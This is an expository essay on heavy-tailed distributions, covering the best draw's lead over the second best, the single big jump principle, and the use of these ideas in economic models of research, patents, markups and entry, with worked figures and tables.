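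When a quantity has a natural zero, the constant lead ratio can be used to check for a power law. Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, takes pairs of draws above a threshold and divides the difference between them by their sum. For a continuous distribution with a lowest possible value, the average of this relative gap is the same at every threshold if and only if the distribution is Pareto. The average is 0.57 for α = 0.5, 0.39 for α = 1, 0.23 for α = 2 and 0.16 for α = 3. Unlike methods based on average excesses over a threshold, this one works even when the mean is infinite.

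Klar applies the check to 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims. The relative gap stays between 0.25 and 0.35 as the threshold rises, which corresponds to α between about 1.8 and 1.1. For 40 losses from wind catastrophes, the relative gap falls from 0.45 to 0.16, which is evidence against a Pareto distribution, although earlier goodness-of-fit tests on the same losses had not rejected one. The 0.16 figure is based on only ten losses, so the wind data are at best suggestive. Still, the case shows that passing a standard test on a small sample is weak support for a power law.

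### From a lead in logarithms to a lead in time

A lead in logarithms turns into a lead in time when divided by the rate of progress, provided that progress is exponential. If the quantity grows at rate g, so that its natural logarithm rises by g each year, then

lead in years = ln(M₁/M₂) / g

This is how long steady progress would take to carry the second-best result up to the present best.

Suppose that α = 2 and the quantity doubles every year, so g = 0.69. The median lead ratio is 1.41, whose logarithm is 0.35, so the median lead is 0.35/0.69, or about half a year. The mean lead is 0.5/0.69, or about 0.72 years. A lead of more than three years requires a ratio above 8, which has a 1 in 64 chance of occurring. In general, the median lead is 1/α doubling times, so a quantity that doubles every four months has a median lead of two months at the same α.

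The lead in time doesn't depend on the number of teams. When α = 2, a field with 10,000 teams has ten times the lead in levels of a field with 100, but the same lead in time if both fields progress at the same rate.

The example takes the rate of progress as given, which makes sense if progress comes from outside the draws, for instance from cheaper equipment that improves everyone's results. The answer changes if the frontier advances only because researchers make more draws from the same distribution. Suppose the total number of draws doubles every two years. With α = 2, each doubling multiplies the typical best by 1.41, which is also the median lead ratio, so the median lead is two years. With α = 0.5, both factors are 4, and the median lead is again two years.

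In this second case α cancels out, because a heavier tail increases the lead and the rate of progress by the same proportion. Roughly the same holds for thinner tails, because the expected lead is close to the rise in the average best draw per unit of ln n. The expected lead in time then depends only on how fast the number of draws grows. Inferring a long lead in time from a heavy tail therefore requires assuming that something other than additional draws sets the pace of progress.

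### Tails heavier than any power law

Some distributions have tails so heavy that the best draw's lead grows even when measured in logarithms. *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (2018) calls a variable superheavy-tailed if its logarithm is itself heavy-tailed. Klar uses a slightly stricter definition, based on the gap between two draws as a share of their sum when the smaller draw is very large. This share tends to zero for stretched exponentials of every shape, keeps a fixed distribution for power laws, and tends to 1 for superheavy tails. In the superheavy case, one draw is typically many times larger than the other even when both are huge.

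These three outcomes match the earlier classification of tails by failure rate, applied to the logarithms of the draws. The gap between the logarithms of the best and second-best draws shrinks for a lognormal, settles for a power law and grows for a superheavy tail.

Klar's example is the log-Cauchy distribution. Jones's case, a value whose logarithm is Pareto, is simpler to calculate. If that Pareto has α = 2, the lead in logarithms follows the table above, with a median of 3.3 for 100 teams and 33 for 10,000. The best result is then typically about 28 times the second best with 100 teams and more than 10¹⁴ times with 10,000.

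## When the largest discovery outweighs the rest together

When the values of discoveries are added together, the best discovery matters in proportion to its share of the total. If the values are heavy-tailed and the total is unusually large, a single discovery is probably responsible. This is true of every heavy tail in common use, including the lognormal. For a single discovery to make up much of an ordinary total, the tail must be much heavier, roughly a power law with α below 1.

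### Unusually large totals

Suppose two teams each draw from a Pareto distribution with tail x^(−α), and the sum of their draws exceeds some large x. Pick a small fraction δ, such as 1%. The sum can exceed x only if at least one draw exceeds (1 − δ)x or both draws exceed δx. The first event has a chance of at most 2(1 − δ)^(−α) x^(−α), and the second has a chance of δ^(−2α) x^(−2α). The chance that the larger draw alone exceeds x is close to 2x^(−α). Dividing by it shows that the ratio of the two chances, sum above x to maximum above x, is at most about

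(1 − δ)^(−α) + ½ δ^(−2α) x^(−α)

For any fixed δ > 0, the second term goes to 0 as x grows, and a small enough δ brings the first term arbitrarily close to 1. The ratio is at least 1, because a sum of positive draws is at least as large as its largest term. So the ratio tends to 1. With α = 2, it is 1.52 at x = 10, 1.04 at x = 100 and 1.004 at x = 1,000.

This result is the principle of a single big jump. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, define a distribution of positive values as subexponential if the chance that the sum of two draws exceeds x, divided by the chance that one draw does, tends to 2. They show that the principle then holds for any fixed number of draws:

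P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(largest of X₁, …, Xₙ > x) → 1 as x → ∞

All subexponential distributions are heavy-tailed. A heavy-tailed distribution is also subexponential unless its tail is so irregular that the ratio for two draws has no limit, and Foss and his co-authors call those exceptions pathological. Power laws, lognormals and stretched exponentials with b below 1 are all subexponential.

Multiplying thin-tailed quantities can also produce a heavy tail. Foss and colleagues point out that the product of two independent exponential draws is heavy-tailed, as is the product of three normal ones. A project's value can therefore have a heavy tail if it is the product of a few thin-tailed factors.

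Under a thin tail, an unusually large sum usually has several large terms. For two exponential draws with mean 1, the sum exceeds x with probability (1 + x)e^(−x), while the larger draw exceeds x with probability close to 2e^(−x). The ratio of the first probability to the second is about (1 + x)/2, which is 5.5 at x = 10 and grows with x. For two standard normal draws that add up to 10, the density at (5, 5) is e^25 times the density at (10, 0).

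Foss and colleagues illustrate the difference by fixing the sum of two draws at d and asking how the draws divide it. With densities based on the tail exp(−x^b), there are three outcomes as d grows:

- For b below 1, one draw accounts for nearly all of d.
- For b = 1, every split is equally likely, whatever d is.
- For b above 1, each draw accounts for about half of d.

The lognormal behaves like the first case, although a single large draw comes to dominate only gradually as the total grows. With σ = 1, the chance that one of two draws exceeds 20 is about 24 times the chance that both exceed 10. The chance that one exceeds 100 is about 2,000 times the chance that both exceed 50.

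Lehtomaa (2018) points out in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* that mathematicians don't agree on an exact definition of the principle. Some define it by the ratio of chances above, and others by how the draws divide a fixed sum. The two definitions can give different results, as they do for a density proportional to e^(−x−√x). This density has a thin tail and so isn't subexponential, yet when two draws from it have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. If the density is instead proportional to e^(−x+√x), the tail is heavier but the two draws split a large sum evenly.

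In these examples, the split of a large sum between two draws depends on whether the logarithm of the density curves upward or downward far out in the tail. An upward curve favours uneven splits and makes the failure rate fall. (The note has the second relation backwards, apparently by mistake.) In both examples the failure rate tends to 1, so the lead of the best of n draws tends to an exponential variable with mean 1. How two draws share a large sum therefore doesn't determine how the lead behaves when many teams take part.

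### How large is unusually large?

The principle applies when the number of draws, n, is fixed and x grows. If n grows too, x must grow fast enough for the principle to hold. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2007) studies how large x must be, for each n, before the chance that the sum exceeds x is close to n times the chance that a single draw does.

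The total of a thousand Pareto draws with α = 3 averages 1,500, with a standard deviation of about 27, and the largest draw is typically about 10. A total near 1,500 therefore doesn't require an unusually large draw. But nearly all totals above 1,700 come from one draw above 200 and an ordinary total from the others. The chance that at least one of the thousand draws exceeds 200 is about 1 in 8,000, while the normal approximation from the central limit theorem puts the chance of a total above 1,700 at only about 1 in 7 trillion.

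*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni, 2019) treats the principle as a complement to the central limit theorem. The theorem describes the middle of the distribution of the total and the principle describes its far tail, so the principle holds for every positive α, including values above 2. The paper also notes that the principle works with few draws, whereas extreme value theory usually needs many.

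If project outputs are heavy-tailed and a field's total output in some period is far above what its number of projects would predict, one exceptional project is the likely cause. This doesn't imply that one project dominates in a typical period.

### Ordinary totals

For Pareto draws, Rényi's representation gives the average of the total divided by the best draw. The logarithm of the best draw divided by the k-th best is a sum of independent terms Z/(αj), one for each j from 1 to k − 1. Undoing the logarithm shows that the k-th best draw, as a fraction of the best, averages

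α/(α + 1) × 2α/(2α + 1) × … × (k − 1)α/((k − 1)α + 1)

With α = 0.5, the second-best draw averages 1/3 of the best, the third 1/6 and the fourth 1/10. The total of all draws, as a multiple of the best, therefore averages 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 + …, which tends to 2. For any α below 1, this average tends to 1/(1 − α).

Darling (1952), in *The influence of the maximum term*, began the systematic study of this ratio. He showed that for α between 0 and 1, under some regularity conditions, the total divided by the best draw converges to a random limit. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, credits the limiting mean of 1/(1 − α) to Bingham and Teugels. In 1981 they also proved the converse, that for positive draws a limiting mean of this form implies a power-law tail, up to a slowly varying factor.

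| Tail index α | Average of total ÷ best, n = 1,000 | Average of total ÷ best, n = 1 million | As n grows further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | tends to 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 8.0 | tends to 10 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | grows like ln n |
| 1.5 | 25 | 269 | grows like n^(1/3) |
| 2 | 55 | 1,771 | grows like n^(1/2) |
| 3 | 133 | 13,394 | grows like n^(2/3) |

The best draw can fairly be said to dominate the total at α = 0.5, but the common claim that it does so for every α below 1 is too strong near 1. At α = 0.9, the total approaches an average of ten times the best draw as the number of draws grows. The boundary at α = 1 matters little for a thousand draws, since the table shows the total averaging 5.6 times the best draw at α = 0.9 and 7.5 times at α = 1.

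The maximum's share of the total is 1/R, where R is the total divided by the best draw, and its average has to be calculated separately from the average of R. Nguyen gives a formula for the limiting average of e^(−sR). Integrating that formula over all positive s gives the average share, which is about 63% for α = 0.5 and 22% for α = 0.9. The second figure is well above one tenth because samples in which one value is much larger than the rest raise the average share a lot.

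The Poisson–Dirichlet law gives the joint limiting distribution of all the ranked shares. *Limit Theorems Associated With The Pitman-Yor Process (2016)* writes the k-th largest share as Γₖ^(−1/α) divided by the sum of all such terms, where Γₖ = Z₁ + … + Zₖ and the Zᵢ are the same exponential variables that gave the limits of the best and second-best draws earlier.

The chance that the best draw is worth more than all the others combined has a simpler form. At most one draw can exceed the sum of the rest, so the chance that some draw does so is n times the chance that a particular one does. A Pareto draw exceeds s with chance s^(−α), so the answer is n times the average of S^(−α), where S is the sum of the other n − 1 draws. For α below 1, this tends to

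sin(πα) / (πα)

The probability that the best discovery outweighs the rest together is 64% for α = 0.5 and 11% for α = 0.9, and it falls to zero as α approaches 1. Even with α well below 1, the best discovery may or may not outweigh the rest, and collecting more draws from the same distribution never makes either outcome certain.

Nguyen proves that, in the limit of many draws, a smaller α always gives a larger expected share. The motivation came from wireless networks, where the best draw is the signal from the base station that serves a phone and the other draws are interference. A network designer wants the best draw to outweigh the rest, so they prefer a heavier tail.

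### When the share goes to one

As α falls towards 0, the expected share rises towards 100%. It reaches that limit for slowly varying tails, in which doubling x leaves the chance of exceeding it almost unchanged once x is large. Darling showed that the expected ratio of the total to the best draw tends to 1 when the tail varies slowly. Nguyen credits Maller and Resnick with the 1984 result that the share tends to 1 in probability if and only if the tail varies slowly.

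Jones's log-Pareto example and the log-Cauchy distribution both have slowly varying tails. With enough draws from either, one draw is nearly the whole total.

If a tail isn't slowly varying, the largest draw can still make up almost all of the total at some sample sizes but not at others. Pavlenkov (2026), in *Subsequential Version of Breiman's Conjecture*, gives an exact condition for this and constructs an example. The example's tail falls about as slowly as 1/ln x but also halves abruptly at widely spaced values, the first near 15 and the second near 5 × 10²³. Because of these abrupt halvings, many draws land exactly on those values. At sample sizes where the largest draw is likely to be one of them, several draws may tie for the largest and split the total. At suitable sizes in between, one draw makes up almost the whole total. No real dataset is likely to look like this, but the example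 shows that a share close to 1 at one sample size doesn't guarantee a share close to 1 at a larger one.

### When the share goes to zero

At α = 1, the ratio of the total to the best draw averages exactly 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is also the expected number of records in n draws. The best draw's share of the total therefore shrinks only about as fast as 1/log n. Squaring the number of draws, from a thousand to a million, roughly halves it.

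At α = 1, the total still depends heavily on its largest terms as a group. *On the extremal theory of continued fractions* works this out for the whole numbers in the continued fraction of a typical real number, which also have a tail with α = 1. When there are very many terms, the few largest are negligible compared with the whole sum, but the largest N^γ of N terms contribute a fraction γ of it. With γ = 0.5, the largest thousand of a million terms make up about half the total.

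Many summaries give a finite mean as the condition for the maximum's share to vanish, but Pareto draws with α = 1 have an infinite mean and their share vanishes anyway. The discrepancy comes from two senses of "vanish". In O'Brien (1980), in *A limit theorem for sample maxima and heavy branches in Galton–Watson trees*, the share tends to zero in probability if and only if a certain function is slowly varying. That function is the average draw when every draw above x counts as zero. For a Pareto with α = 1 it equals ln x, which grows without limit but does vary slowly. According to Nguyen, O'Brien also showed that a finite mean is the exact condition for the stronger, almost-sure sense, in which the share settles at zero along practically every sequence of draws. (Statisticians use this second result to judge from a plot of the share whether a mean is finite.)

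With α = 1, the largest draw's share of the total is probably small at any given large n, but an endless sequence will contain infinitely many draws that each exceed the sum of all earlier ones. The sum of n draws is roughly n ln n, so the next draw has about a 1/(n ln n) chance of exceeding it. Adding these chances from the thousandth draw to the millionth gives about 0.7 expected events. Another 0.7 are expected between the millionth draw and the trillionth. A field with such a tail could therefore look settled for a very long time before one discovery exceeded all earlier ones combined.

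When α is above 1, the mean is finite and the total grows in proportion to n, while the best draw grows only like n^(1/α), so the best draw's share of the total vanishes in both senses. For α between 1 and 2, however, the best draw still governs how far the total deviates from its expected value. Nguyen reports another theorem of Bingham and Teugels, in which the total minus (n − 1) times the mean, divided by the best draw, has a non-constant random limit. The deviations are thus about as large as the best draw. Their variance is infinite, and their distribution doesn't approach a normal one.

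When α is above 2, the variance is finite and the ordinary central limit theorem applies. The total's standard deviation then grows like the square root of n, faster than the best draw does. For α = 3, going from a thousand draws to a million raises the total's standard deviation from 27 to 866, but the typical best draw only from 10 to 100. A single draw therefore has little influence on the total or its ordinary fluctuations.

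The lognormal has a finite mean and variance, so the largest draw's share of the total also shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. With σ = 1, the typical best of 1,000 draws is 1.3% of the average total. But when σ is large, the share can remain substantial until the sample is very large. With σ = 3, it is 12% for 1,000 draws and 1.7% for a million, and half of the average total comes from the top 0.13% of draws. The local tail index near the typical best of those 1,000 draws is about 1.1. Someone who saw only a thousand projects from this distribution could easily conclude that one discovery can outweigh the rest, and would need a much larger sample to see otherwise.

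### A large lead with a small share

Among 1,000 Pareto draws with α = 1.5, the typical best is 1,000^(1/1.5) = 100. A single draw has mean α/(α − 1) = 3, so the total averages 3,000, though it usually falls somewhat below that. A best draw of 100 would be about 3% of the total.

The expected best draw is higher, at about 268, because a few samples contain an enormous draw. Dividing 268 by the expected total of 3,000 gives a share of 9%. Nguyen cites a 2007 theorem of Downey and Wright that this method gives the expected share in the limit for any α above 1. With only 1,000 draws, the result is too high because an enormous best draw also enlarges the total. Averaging the share across samples gives about 7%, and the median share is between 4% and 5%.

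By the 1/α rule, the expected lead is two thirds of the expected best, or about 179, while the second-best draw averages only 89. If these draws were research projects whose results add up, the 999 projects below the best would supply well over 90% of the value in most samples, which fits Hanson's picture of many small innovations, but the best project would still be far ahead of the second best.

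As the number of draws grows, the best draw's share of the total shrinks, even though its expected lead over the second-best increases. With a million draws, the typical best is 10,000 and the average total is 3 million, so the best draw's share falls to about 0.3%. The expected lead rises a hundredfold, to about 17,900.

The best draw is much less likely to outweigh all the others together than to be more than twice the second best. Among 1,000 draws, the best has a 35% chance of being more than twice the second best. It would need a value of roughly 3,000 to outweigh the other 999 together, and the chance of that is about 0.6%. With a million draws, the first chance is still 35%, but the second falls to about 0.02%.

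## Growth and the winner's reward in models of research

Economists use the best of many draws to explain how fast technology improves and how much the inventor of the best technique can earn. Both depend on the gap between the best draw and the second best.

### Steady growth from a power law

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an early version of the 1997 article, starts from a puzzle in American data. Over three decades, the number of scientists and engineers employed in industry rose sharply and productivity kept growing, but the number of patents on American inventions hardly changed.

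In the model, each idea is a draw for one of many products, and an inventor gets a patent only if the idea beats every earlier idea for that product. Since the nth idea has a 1/n chance of setting a record, the number of patents per product each year is close to the growth rate of the total number of ideas. If that total grows by 4% a year, each product gets a patent about once every 25 years, so patenting stays flat even as the number of researchers grows.

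For productivity to grow at a constant rate with flat patenting, patents must on average improve on the previous best by a constant percentage. Kortum looked for a tail under which the whole distribution of percentage improvements stays the same as the frontier advances. Suppose that draws start at 1, and let G(x) be the chance that a draw exceeds x. If a draw beats the current best x, it also exceeds xy with probability G(xy)/G(x). If this probability doesn't depend on x, it must equal its value at x = 1, which is G(y). So

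G(xy) = G(x) G(y)

Only a power law, x^(−α), satisfies this equation for all x and y of at least 1. Kortum points out that the exponential distribution has the matching property for absolute improvements, which is memorylessness.

Each new record multiplies the frontier by a random factor that follows the same Pareto law as the lead ratio. The lecture note *Innovation as a search process* calculates the average improvement as 1/(α − 1), or 50% for α = 3. The average improvement in logarithms is 1/α. If the number of draws grows at rate g, the frontier grows at rate g/α. Kortum (2012), in *Trade, Growth, and Macroeconomics*, smooths this growth by averaging over many products, as Jones does.

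Improvements can be small even under a power law. In this model, 1/α is also the percentage by which productivity rises when the stock of past research grows by 1%. According to Kortum's 1994 paper, econometric estimates of that percentage were generally below 0.1. This would put α above 10 and the average improvement below about 11%.

If the number of researchers stays constant, growth fades because each new idea is less likely than the last to be a record. *Innovation as a search process* avoids this by assuming that the lowest possible draw rises in proportion to the frontier, as if researchers learned where to look. Kortum's 1997 article also lets past research improve the distribution, but only to a limited degree, because patents per researcher fell and strong spillovers would have prevented that.

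The case for a power law is weaker if the whole distribution scales up with the frontier. Each new draw then equals the frontier multiplied by a factor from a fixed distribution, so records are proportional improvements whether that distribution's tail is thin or heavy.

### Steady growth from thin tails

Jones gets steady growth without a power law or a shifting distribution. His theorem covers any continuous distribution with a strictly falling tail. If Z is the best of K independent draws, then as K grows,

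Pr[K × G(Z) ≥ m] → e^(−m)

To see why, suppose a single draw exceeds some level with chance m/K. Then K × G(Z) is at least m exactly when none of the K draws exceeds that level, which happens with chance (1 − m/K)^K. This chance tends to e^(−m) as K grows. The best draw therefore moves out along the tail to roughly the point that one draw in K exceeds. How fast it moves depends on both the number of draws and the shape of the tail.

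Under an exponential tail, the best of K draws grows like ln K. If K grows by a constant percentage each year, the best draw rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. Jones restores exponential growth by letting K grow much faster. Suppose researchers have evaluated every recipe they can make from N ingredients. Each recipe either includes or leaves out each ingredient, so there are K = 2^N recipes. Then ln K is proportional to N, so the best recipe improves at the same percentage rate as N.

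| Tail | Best of K draws grows roughly like | Growth if K grows at a constant rate g | Growth if K = 2^N and N grows at a constant rate h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | K^(1/α) | steady at g/α | accelerates |
| Lognormal (σ = 1) | e^(√(2 ln K)) | fades | accelerates |
| Exponential | ln K | fades | steady at h |
| Normal | √(ln K) | fades | steady at h/2 |
| Gompertz | ln ln K | fades | fades |

Jones proves that combinatorial growth in draws produces steady growth if and only if the local tail index rises like a power of x far out in the tail. The lognormal's tail is too heavy to meet this condition and the Gompertz's is too thin, although both distributions belong to the Gumbel family.

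The model assumes an enormous amount of research, since a hundred ingredients make about 10³⁰ recipes, far more than anyone could test. Jones replies that researchers may be able to discard most bad combinations at a glance, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. The assumption of independent draws is harder to defend, because two recipes that share 99 ingredients will probably have similar values. Jones expects the result to hold if these correlations weaken quickly, but leaves the question open.

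### The same growth from different steps

In both models, the growth rate of the frontier is the product of two numbers:

growth rate = records per product per year × average rise in log productivity per record

The number of records per year equals the growth rate of K. In Kortum's model, this rate is g and the average log rise is 1/α, so their product is g/α.

In Jones's model, K = 2^N grows at rate h × N ln 2. With an exponential tail of mean 1, each record raises the best draw by 1 on average. The best draw is about N ln 2, so the proportional rise is about 1/(N ln 2). Multiplying this by K's growth rate gives h, because N cancels out. Jones notes that the absolute gap between the best two ideas stays constant here while the proportional gap shrinks. Kortum already calculated growth as frequency times size for the power law in a 1994 paper. Neither author sets out the application to Jones's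 model or the comparison below.

| | Power law, α = 2, draws grow 4% a year | Exponential tail, 100 ingredients, growing 2% a year | The same economy 35 years later, 200 ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records per product per year | 0.04 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Average rise in log productivity per record | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Growth rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Average lead, in years of progress | 25 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

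In the power-law economy, a typical product goes decades without improving and then improves by about 41% (the median jump) in one step. In the exponential economy, it improves more than once a year, by about 1% each time, and the improvements become smaller and more frequent over time. Both economies grow at a steady 2% on average, so the average growth rate alone doesn't show which tail an economy has.

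The last row differs so much because draws must grow much faster when the tail is thinner to produce the same 2%, and faster growth in draws shortens the lead in time.

Counting records would help distinguish the models. Jones observes that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the constant flow in Kortum's model. But in 2019 they received 186,000, or 390,000 including patents to foreign inventors. Jones argues that if each patent still brought the same proportional improvement, growth should have risen about eightfold, and it hasn't.

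Changes in patent law could explain part of the increase, so Jones uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, which Kelly and colleagues identified by comparing each patent's text with those of earlier and later patents. Their number rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980, although it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, and then rose about eightfold between 1980 and 2002.

This evidence favours smaller steps, but it isn't decisive. Both models hold the number of products fixed. If the economy has many more kinds of product than it did in 1950, total patents could rise even if patents per product and the size of each step stayed the same. A count of records also measures only how fast the number of draws is growing. We can use it to learn about the tail only if we also know the growth rate and the distribution hasn't shifted.

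### The lead as the winner's reward

Suppose several firms sell versions of a product that cost the same to make, and a buyer wants one. If the best version is worth $100 to the buyer and the second best $90, the firm with the best version can charge up to $10 above cost before the buyer prefers the second best at cost. Economists call this limit pricing, and the winner's profit is the $10 gap in value between the two versions. The same rule applies in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid and keeps the difference.

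Gabaix and colleagues find that firms charge roughly the same markup even when they don't know who is ahead. They study a model by the economists Perloff and Salop in which n identical firms set prices first, and a buyer's taste for each product is then a random draw. The buyer picks the product with the largest difference between taste and price. For large n, the equilibrium markup, meaning price minus cost, is about

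1 / (n f(q) Γ(2 + γ))

The markup is proportional to the expected lead, which is Γ(1 − γ)/(n f(q)), where q is the typical best draw, f is the density, and γ is 1/α for a power law and 0 for the Gumbel family. In the Gumbel family the markup and the expected lead become equal as n grows, while for a power law with α = 2 the markup is about 42% of the expected lead. Intuitively, a firm's price matters only if its product is at or near the top of the buyer's list, so each firm sets its price as if it had won and charges roughly its likely margin over the next-best product.

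As the number of firms grows, the elasticity of the markup with respect to that number tends to γ, so 1% more firms changes the markup by about γ%. For uniform draws γ is −1, so doubling the number of firms halves the markup. For a power law with α = 2, multiplying the number of firms by 100 multiplies the markup by 10.

With normal draws, the markup falls very slowly as the number of firms grows. Gabaix and colleagues calculate that the markup with 1,000 firms is 47% of the markup with 10 firms, and with a million firms it is still 32%. In the textbook Cournot model, where firms choose quantities rather than prices, the markup with 1,000 firms would be 1% of the markup with 10.

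The lognormal also has γ = 0, but its markup rises with entry. The elasticity of the lead with respect to the number of draws approaches zero so slowly that entry can still have a sizable effect at realistic numbers of firms. From 1,000 draws to a million, the lead grows by a factor of about 3.6, an average elasticity of about 0.18.

Gabaix and colleagues cite mutual funds as evidence of high markups in crowded markets. The funds charged more than 1% of assets a year in most asset classes, even those with hundreds of competing funds. They also cite a study of retail markets that suggests markups fall as markets grow. Neither example shows whether a thin or heavy tail applies, and a model with identical firms can't explain why some firms charge much more than others.

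### Markups that follow the lead ratio

In *Plants and Productivity in International Trade*, Bernard, Eaton and colleagues (2003) apply limit pricing to producers whose efficiencies follow a Fréchet law. The lowest-cost producer supplies the market, at a price that can't exceed the runner-up's cost. That price divided by its own cost is then the lead ratio of the two producers, adjusted for wages and transport costs. When there are many potential producers, this ratio exceeds m with probability m^(−α), regardless of their exact number.

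The markup also has a ceiling, because buyers switch to other goods if the price rises too far. If the elasticity of substitution between goods, σ, is above 1, raising the price above σ/(σ − 1) times cost reduces profit. Once the markup reaches this ceiling, a larger lead lowers the price and increases sales instead of raising the markup.

de Blas and Russ (2010), in *Teams of Rivals*, use the estimates α = 3.6 and σ = 3.79 from Bernard and colleagues. These put the ceiling at 36% above cost and, with many producers, the average markup at about 21%. De Blas and Russ also work out what happens with few producers. With two, half of the winners charge the maximum markup. With twenty, 34% do, and with an unlimited number, 33% do. Entry therefore reduces markups at first, but has almost no effect after the first twenty or so producers.

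The productivity estimates that Kortum cites imply an α above 10, far higher than 3.6, so the two values can't both describe the same tail of ideas. Differences in efficiency between countries may have causes other than luck in research, and the productivity estimates may leave out part of what research contributes.

Thin tails shrink the winner's reward. With an exponential tail and 100 ingredients, the proportional lead is only about 1.4%, and it keeps shrinking. Jones notes that if ideas are this small, markups and productivity differences between firms both disappear in the long run. A market that rewarded inventors only with the lead would then give them less and less reason to do research, and growth would slow. Keeping a constant share of people in research would still produce steady growth, so the slowdown would come from the shrinking reward rather than a shortage of ideas. Jones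 concludes that economists would need another explanation for stable markups.

Patent law also affects what the winner earns. In Kortum's 1994 model, nobody else may sell a version whose quality lies between the previous record and the patented one. The winner therefore keeps a markup based on the original jump in quality until someone beats the patented version. Without this protection, the markup would shrink as the winner's lead shrank.

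### Entering a crowded field

The nth attempt raises the expected value of the best discovery by 1/n times the expected lead, which is the average gap between the best and second-best of n discoveries. If each attempt costs c, another attempt is worth making as long as that gain exceeds c. At the optimal number of attempts, total spending therefore equals the expected lead.

If n identical teams compete and the winner's reward equals its lead over the second-best team, each team has a 1/n chance of winning, so its expected reward is the expected lead divided by n. This equals the expected improvement from adding the nth team, because a new winner raises the record by exactly its lead. Teams therefore keep entering until the expected improvement from one more attempt just covers its cost, which makes the number of teams efficient. A fixed prize attracts too many teams whenever it is larger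 than the expected lead.

Adding teams lowers each team's expected reward in all the usual cases, even when the winner's reward rises. Going from 10 teams to 1,000 divides a team's expected reward by more than 180 with normal draws, by 100 with exponential draws and by about 10 with Pareto draws at α = 2. The expected reward falls less with a heavy tail, but with Pareto draws it still falls as long as α is above 1.

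Product developers face the same choice when they decide how many designs to test in parallel. de Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, report a solution by Dahan and Mendelson from 2001. If the profits of designs follow a Gumbel law with scale b, the best number of tests is b/c. If they follow a Fréchet law with the same scale, it is

[ (b / (αc)) × Γ(1 − 1/α) ]^(α/(α − 1))

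With b = $1 million and c = $10,000, the developer should run 100 tests in the Gumbel case, on a budget of $1 million. In the Fréchet case with α = 2, the developer should run about 7,850 tests, on a budget of $79 million. A lower cost per test increases total spending under a heavy tail, but not under an exponential one. If the cost halves, the Gumbel developer should run twice as many tests on the same budget, while the Fréchet developer should run four times as many and double the budget.

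De Treville and colleagues applied the theory to a venture capital firm that received 3,631 proposals over 11 years. The firm evaluated about 700, invested in 35, and turned away 66 promising ones because its staff were too busy. Since the best of n draws from a power law grows like n^γ, with γ = 0.4 here, evaluating about 9% more deals should raise the portfolio's value by about 3.5%, or $5 million on an average portfolio of $151 million.

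The estimate of γ is rough because it came from the returns of companies that went public, not from the firm's own deals. The tail also matters less here than the formula suggests. The formula implies no gain from extra deals when γ = 0, but if deal values were exponential, which is one case of γ = 0, the average of the best 35 would still rise by a little over 2% when the number of deals went from 700 to 766.

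The efficiency result depends on the winner keeping the whole lead. If imitation halves the winner's reward, the number of teams that can break even falls by half with exponential draws and by three quarters with Pareto draws at α = 2. Imitation therefore deters more research when the tail is heavy, even though each success is worth more. If losing teams can learn from the winner's idea, some copying may still be worthwhile.

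In his full model of the economy, Kortum finds too much research for a wide range of parameter values, though he doesn't prove it in general. This happens because firms with market power pay production workers less than the value of what they add, which pushes too many people into research, and not because inventors race each other. Kortum thinks that adding knowledge spillovers would quite likely reverse the result. Researchers in his model also can't choose which product to work on, so they can't leave a crowded product for a neglected one.

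Differences between teams affect which of them should enter. In the earlier example of nine exponential teams with mean 1 and a tenth with mean 2, the stronger team wins 28% of the time and leads by 2 on average when it does, so its expected reward is 0.57. Each weaker team's expected reward is only 0.08. If an attempt costs 0.09, ten teams with mean 1 could all expect a profit, but the nine weaker teams in this example can expect a loss.

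## Estimating the tail from data on inventions

Economists have measured the value of inventions by asking patent owners, adding up licence royalties, following the share prices of start-ups and counting citations. Most of these measures have heavy tails, which implies that the best invention's lead over the second-best grows with the number of inventions. It is much less certain that the tail is a power law, or that α is below 1.

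### The Hill estimator

The most popular way to estimate α is a method that Hill published in 1975. For Pareto draws, Rényi's representation gives the gap between the j-th and (j + 1)-th largest logarithms a mean of 1/(αj), so j times that gap has mean 1/α for every j. The Hill estimator averages the top k of these scaled gaps, the form used by Kevei and Viharos (2024), in *Generalized Rényi statistics*:

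estimate of 1/α = (1/k) × [ ln(M₁/M₂) + 2 ln(M₂/M₃) + … + k ln(Mₖ/Mₖ₊₁) ]

The estimate simplifies to the average logarithm of the top k draws after dividing each by the (k + 1)-th. When k = 1, it is the logarithm of the lead ratio.

Suppose that the six most valuable patents in a sample are worth 100, 50, 40, 25, 20 and 10. Dividing the first five by the sixth gives 10, 5, 4, 2.5 and 2. The average of their logarithms is 1.38, so the estimate of α is 1/1.38, or 0.72. With only five ratios, the 95% range for α is wide, from 0.24 to 1.48. With more ratios, the margin of error on 1/α is about 196% divided by √k, where k is the number of ratios, so a hundred ratios give a margin of about 20%.

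Choosing k is the hard part. A small k makes the estimate noisy, while a large k includes draws too small to follow the power law. Kevei and Viharos simulated 5,000 draws from a slightly distorted Pareto distribution and found that the estimator worked only for small k. They also point out that the usual margin of error relies on an assumption about the tail that nobody can verify in practice.

A bigger problem is that the estimator produces a value for α even when the tail isn't a power law, and Rojo and Ott warn that the output gives no sign of this. For a large lognormal sample with σ = 2, the estimate is about 1.06 from the top 10% of draws, 1.48 from the top 1% and 1.81 from the top 0.1%. A lognormal has no true α, so the estimate keeps rising as the analyst looks further out. With a few hundred draws, the top 1% contains too few values to show the rise, and the analyst may report an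 α of about 1.

### What inventions earned

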